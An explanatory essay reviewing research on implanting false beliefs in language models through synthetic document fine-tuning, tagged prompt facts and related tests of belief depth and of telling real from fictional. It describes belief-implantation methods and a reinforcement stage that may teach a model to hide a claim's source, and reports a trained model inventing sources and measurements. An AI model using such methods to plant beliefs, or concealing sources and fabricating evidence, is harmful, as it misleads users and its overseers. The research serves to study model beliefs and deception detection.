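If a finished chatbot treats Norminsk as a real city, the name may have appeared in its training data, or the chatbot may treat any plausible name as real. Outsiders usually can't tell which, because they don't know everything in the training data. In a training experiment, researchers test a model, train it further on documents they have chosen, and test it again. If the model recommends baking cakes at 350°F before the extra training and at 450°F afterwards, the change must have come from that training.

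### Writing a false fact into the weights

Researchers often train models on invented documents through synthetic document fine-tuning, which is further training on generated documents that treat a chosen false claim as true. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) use false claims such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F. They based their procedure on one that Wang and colleagues published earlier that year.

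The process starts with several paragraphs describing a world in which the claim is true, including background and likely consequences. A language model then proposes types of document, such as news articles and textbooks, comes up with specific documents of each type, and writes and revises them. This produces 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, or 20 million tokens in total.

Slocum and colleagues put a short marker at the start of each synthetic document and add 40,000 ordinary web documents. Without these precautions, the trained model tends to mention the false claim when answering unrelated questions. They then train a chat model, usually Llama 3.3 70B, to predict the text of all these documents, much as in pre-training.

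The variety of the documents matters. When the researchers trained the model on 40,000 paraphrases of the original description instead, it did about as well on direct questions about the claim but much worse on questions that depended on it indirectly.

### How deeply a model believes the claim

A model that answers "450°F" may have learned only to repeat a number. Slocum and colleagues therefore measure "belief depth", or how much an implanted claim behaves like something the model learned in pre-training.

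| Measure | Example of a test | Result after synthetic document fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Generality | Estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot its ovens run | The model usually reasons from the false claim |
| Robustness | Defend the claim for four turns against another model | The model usually keeps to the claim unless it is very implausible |
| Internal representation | Apply a truth probe trained on ordinary statements | The probe usually accepts the false claim and rejects the true one |

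Stating the false claim in a system prompt also worked well on the tests of generality and with the ordinary truth probe, but the prompted model often abandoned the claim when challenged.

The 24 false claims ranged from plausible recent news to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. Implausible claims were the hardest to implant. A model trained on the gravity claim used the false law to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to find errors in a text, so whether it believed the claim depends on the test used. The Alignment Forum post *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* argues that models have a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than clear-cut beliefs. Similarly, a model might plan a trip to an invented town but deny that the town exists when asked directly.

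The model might also be playing a character who believes the claim. To test this, Slocum and colleagues took a model that had not been trained on the synthetic documents and told it to pretend that the claims were true. It kept up the pretence on open-ended questions but did poorly when they also told it to scrutinise its reasoning, while the models trained on the documents mostly kept affirming the claims. This is evidence against a simple pretence. However, the model told to pretend had that instruction in its context, and a model could learn a role in training without any such instruction to reveal it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that beliefs implanted in this way may still be role play or depend on context.

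The internal evidence is mixed too. In a stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in Llama 3.1 8B and trained probes to tell true from false. The probes detected most of the false claims but missed all those about events after the model's knowledge cutoff and three of the five about events shortly before it. One probe relied partly on features that respond to hypothetical scenarios, so the model may represent an implanted claim somewhat like a supposition. But the synthetic documents also contained more expressions of surprise than ordinary web text, and the probe may have picked up on that style.

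### A false fact placed in the prompt

Synthetic document fine-tuning needs a new training run for each set of false claims. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model that would believe any claim placed in a special tag in its prompt. Each synthetic training document followed a tag stating the false fact it assumed, and they trained the model to predict the document but not the tag. They then put an unfamiliar false fact in the tag and asked the model questions.

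In one example, the tag contains the false facts that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas. The question is roughly how far above sea level Canada's capital is. A model might reply "About 3,000 metres", as though it knew this already, or "According to the facts provided, about 3,000 metres". Sutradhar and Roger count only the first reply as belief, and only if the model doesn't cite the prompt in its reasoning either. Before training, their main model, Qwen3-8B, almost always cited the prompt when it went along with a false fact.

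On simple questions about unseen facts, the belief rate was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. Between 100 and 10,000 facts, each tenfold increase added about 0.1. These figures may include some replies that cite the prompt, because an appendix gives a lower rate of about 0.54 for belief without citing the prompt after training on 100 facts.

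The unseen facts came from the same generator as the training facts. After 4,000 training facts, belief without citing reached about 0.6 on false claims from two public datasets, compared with about 0.76 on the researchers' own false claims.

Events after the model's knowledge cutoff were a weak point. Its pre-training data didn't cover them, so the model tended to attribute them to the prompt. A weather assistant that writes "The weather service reports heavy rain" would fail this test of belief in the same way, but naming the source would make its reply more useful to a traveller.

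Sutradhar and Roger added a stage of reinforcement learning to discourage citing. The model earned a reward of 1 if it acted on the false fact without mentioning the tag or system prompt anywhere, and 0 otherwise. In some tests, this raised the belief rate to that of models trained separately on each fact. But the reward was nearly the same as the main measure of belief, so the model could have learned to hide a claim's source without believing the claim any more than before. Sutradhar and Roger warn that this makes their evaluations harder to trust.

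Believing and citing can be hard to tell apart, even in a single reply. In one sample, the tag contained the claim that Mark Zuckerberg invented Python in 2015. The model's reasoning included the phrase "as per the given account", yet the judge counted the reply as belief without citing. The user had asked for an answer "based on this account", so the model may have been repeating the question.

Sutradhar and Roger also examined the model's activations with a Jacobian lens, which translates them into the words they make more likely. They counted how many of the top ten words were terms such as "false" or "mistaken". After the original model read a tagged fact, the count averaged 0.534 if the fact was false and 0.007 if it was true. For the model trained with tags, the averages were 0.013 and 0.010, so it no longer seemed to flag the false facts.

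However, the training affected how the models responded to false statements outside the tag. For another set of false statements, placed untagged in the system prompt, the average count fell from 1.74 in the original model to between 0.31 and 0.34 in the trained ones. The models may have become generally less likely to register falsehoods in a system prompt.

### The real-or-fictional test

Training on false facts could also change what a model takes to exist. To measure this, Sutradhar and Roger use a completion test from Nutter and colleagues (2026). The model receives the question "Is X real or fictional?" and the beginning of an answer, "It is". The researchers then compare the probabilities of the next word being "real" or "fictional":

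p(X) = P("real") / [P("real") + P("fictional")].

In an invented example, "real" has a probability of 0.12 and "fictional" 0.28, so p(X) is 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.28), or 0.30. The researchers average p(X) over three wordings of the question and three system prompts, none of which contains a false fact.

One set of 24 pairs matches well-known fictional things with real ones, such as Mordor with Patagonia. Another 24 pairs use newly invented names, such as the city of Brennmark, which is paired with Trondheim in Norway. The separation score is the average p(X) for the real members of a set minus the average for the fictional ones. A score of 1 means the model distinguishes them perfectly, and 0 means it doesn't distinguish them at all.

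For models trained on a single false fact, the averages in the set with newly invented names were 0.963 for real things and 0.343 for invented ones. The separation score is therefore

0.963 − 0.343 = 0.620.

| Fictional things | Model | Average for real things | Average for fictional things | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well known | Original | 0.994 | 0.002 | 0.992 |
| Well known | Trained on one false fact | 0.988 | 0.063 | 0.925 |
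| Well known | Trained on many facts with tags | 0.994 | 0.009 | 0.985 |
| Newly invented | Original | 0.946 | 0.008 | 0.938 |
| Newly invented | Trained on one false fact | 0.963 | 0.343 | 0.620 |
| Newly invented | Trained on many facts with tags | 0.958 | 0.116 | 0.842 |

The models trained on one false fact still judged Trondheim and the other real things to be real. Their scores fell because they had become more willing to accept invented names like Brennmark as real. The training affected their judgments of well-known fiction much less. In P-StaT's prompting tests, familiar fictional cities were also less disruptive than made-up ones.

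The synthetic documents may have taught the models that confident text about an unfamiliar thing is usually about something real. The trained models also write such text. When the tag contained the claim that part of the Antarctic ice sheet had suddenly thickened, a Llama model trained with tags invented a research consortium, a named team leader and detailed measurements to support it. An invented source could make a false claim about a place more convincing.

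The figures for one false fact are averages over 25 models, each trained on 10,000 documents about a different fact. The 95% confidence interval for their separation score on newly invented things, 0.534 to 0.705, is well below the original model's interval of 0.848 to 0.995. The interval for the model trained with tags, 0.755 to 0.916, overlaps the original's, so that model's smaller drop in score is less certain.

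It is also unclear why training with tags did less damage. That training included ordinary requests with the original model's answers, to keep the model's normal behaviour intact. Sutradhar and Roger don't mention such data when they describe training on one fact. Adding the same requests to both kinds of training would show whether they explain the difference.

The test allows only two words and turns off the model's reasoning, so an average of 0.343 doesn't mean that a chatbot would tell a third of its users that Brennmark exists. A chatbot that could reason or search the web might well discover that there is no such city.

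### Whether a label limits what a model learns

Training text includes novels, parodies and false rumours, often with some sign of what they are. A model that learned to use these signs might be trained on a novel set in an invented city without treating the city as real. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, studied a simplified version of this problem, using random strings as labels.

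Researchers gave famous people made-up aliases and trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on two kinds of text. The first was definitions that stated whom an alias stood for, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra, and the second was questions and answers about the person behind each alias. Definitions that followed one label always agreed with those answers, while definitions that followed another label never did.

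The researchers then trained the model on new definitions with both labels, this time without any questions and answers. When they tested it on the new aliases, it had learned more from definitions with the reliable label. The strings alone could not explain this difference, so the model must have learned from the earlier examples which label to rely on. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that the labels came to work like "the following statement is true" and "the following statement is false".

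The model still learned something from the definitions with the unreliable label. In the first stage, they slightly lowered its accuracy on questions about the same aliases, even though the training answers contradicted them. It is harder to explain why the model, when asked directly for the name behind an alias, did better on definitions with a completely new label than on those with the reliable one.

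Slocum and colleagues varied how credible the sources in their synthetic documents seemed. The model learned the false claim about equally well whether the documents cited well-known people and institutions in support of it, cited invented sources, or named no sources. Replacing technical language with everyday language made the model learn the claim less well on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the reason is unclear.

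These findings may be compatible. In the experiment with aliases, the model saw many examples in which the label predicted whether a definition was useful, while the synthetic documents gave no such evidence about their sources. Neither experiment labelled a document as fiction or explicitly told the model that a document's claims were false. The word "fiction" might have a stronger effect than a famous name, because pre-training text contains many examples of how fiction differs from fact. But the word is an imperfect guide to what is false, since a novel set in Lisbon also contains true statements about the city.

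Experiments by Sutradhar and Roger suggest that a label works better if the model also learns what to do without it. When they trained a model only on tagged documents, false facts still appeared at a rate of 0.56 when no tag was present. They therefore added ordinary requests with no tag, an empty tag or a tag containing an irrelevant fact. Similarly, a model trained on stories that a publisher has labelled "fiction" might also need factual texts about the same places to learn which claims belong only to the story.

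### What novels add

Novels have been part of language models' training data since the early GPT models. In *Generative AI & Fictionality*, Roland and So (2026) tested how novels affect BERT, a 2018 Google model that predicts hidden words from the words on both sides. They trained one version on 2 billion words of Wikipedia and another on 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia plus 500 million words from novels.

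On Wikipedia articles kept out of training, the version trained without novels guessed 65% of hidden words correctly, and the version trained with novels guessed 63%. On novels kept out of training, the version without novels guessed 54% and the version with them 66%. Including novels also lowered the average loss on these novels from 2.38 to 1.66. Loss is higher when the model assigns lower probability to the correct words, and this drop of about 1 bit per word means that the correct word's probability typically doubled.

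Even on Wikipedia, the version with novels was better at predicting certain words, including pronouns such as "you" and "she", words about possibility such as "could" and "would", and words common in dialogue. It was worse at some proper names, including "Michelle" and "Ronnie", but it had also trained on 500 million fewer words of Wikipedia, which may be why. A third version trained on only the 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia would show how much of the difference the novels caused.

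Roland and So also had each version generate 50 sentences. The version trained only on Wikipedia wrote about elections, birds' nests and hit singles, often with dates and places. The version also trained on novels used dialogue in about half its sentences and described characters' thoughts or actions in another quarter. In one, a narrator laughs with someone and feels as if they have "just read a fairy tale".

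This is direct evidence that novels help a model write speakers with experiences and points of view, an ability that persona accounts of chatbots assume. A remark about the sunny afternoon outside would fit easily among these sentences. But Roland and So didn't test whether novels made BERT accept more false statements or treat invented places as real, so the experiment doesn't show whether learning this ability affects what a model treats as true.

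### From small models to larger ones

Most of these models are small by current standards, and the evidence about the effect of size is mixed. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that larger models made more use of the reliable label, and that this effect first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters. Slocum and colleagues report that implanted beliefs are as deep or deeper in larger models. Letting a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters think for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens, made little difference to its false beliefs.

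Sutradhar and Roger trained a model with 27 billion parameters on tagged facts. It acted on about 90% of the tagged facts it had not seen in training, but the rate at which it believed them without citing the prompt was at most 0.2. Unlike the smaller models, it mostly followed the tag openly. Sutradhar and Roger expect more capable models to have firmer prior knowledge and to notice more often when a tagged claim conflicts with it. Training on thousands of documents about one claim may still affect a large model more deeply than a single sentence in its prompt does.

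The fall in separation from 0.938 to 0.620 was measured in models with 8 billion parameters. A larger model might be better at recognising Brennmark as an invention, or it might learn the synthetic documents more thoroughly and become even worse at telling real from fictional. Training models of several sizes on the same documents, then giving each the real-or-fictional test, would show which effect is stronger.
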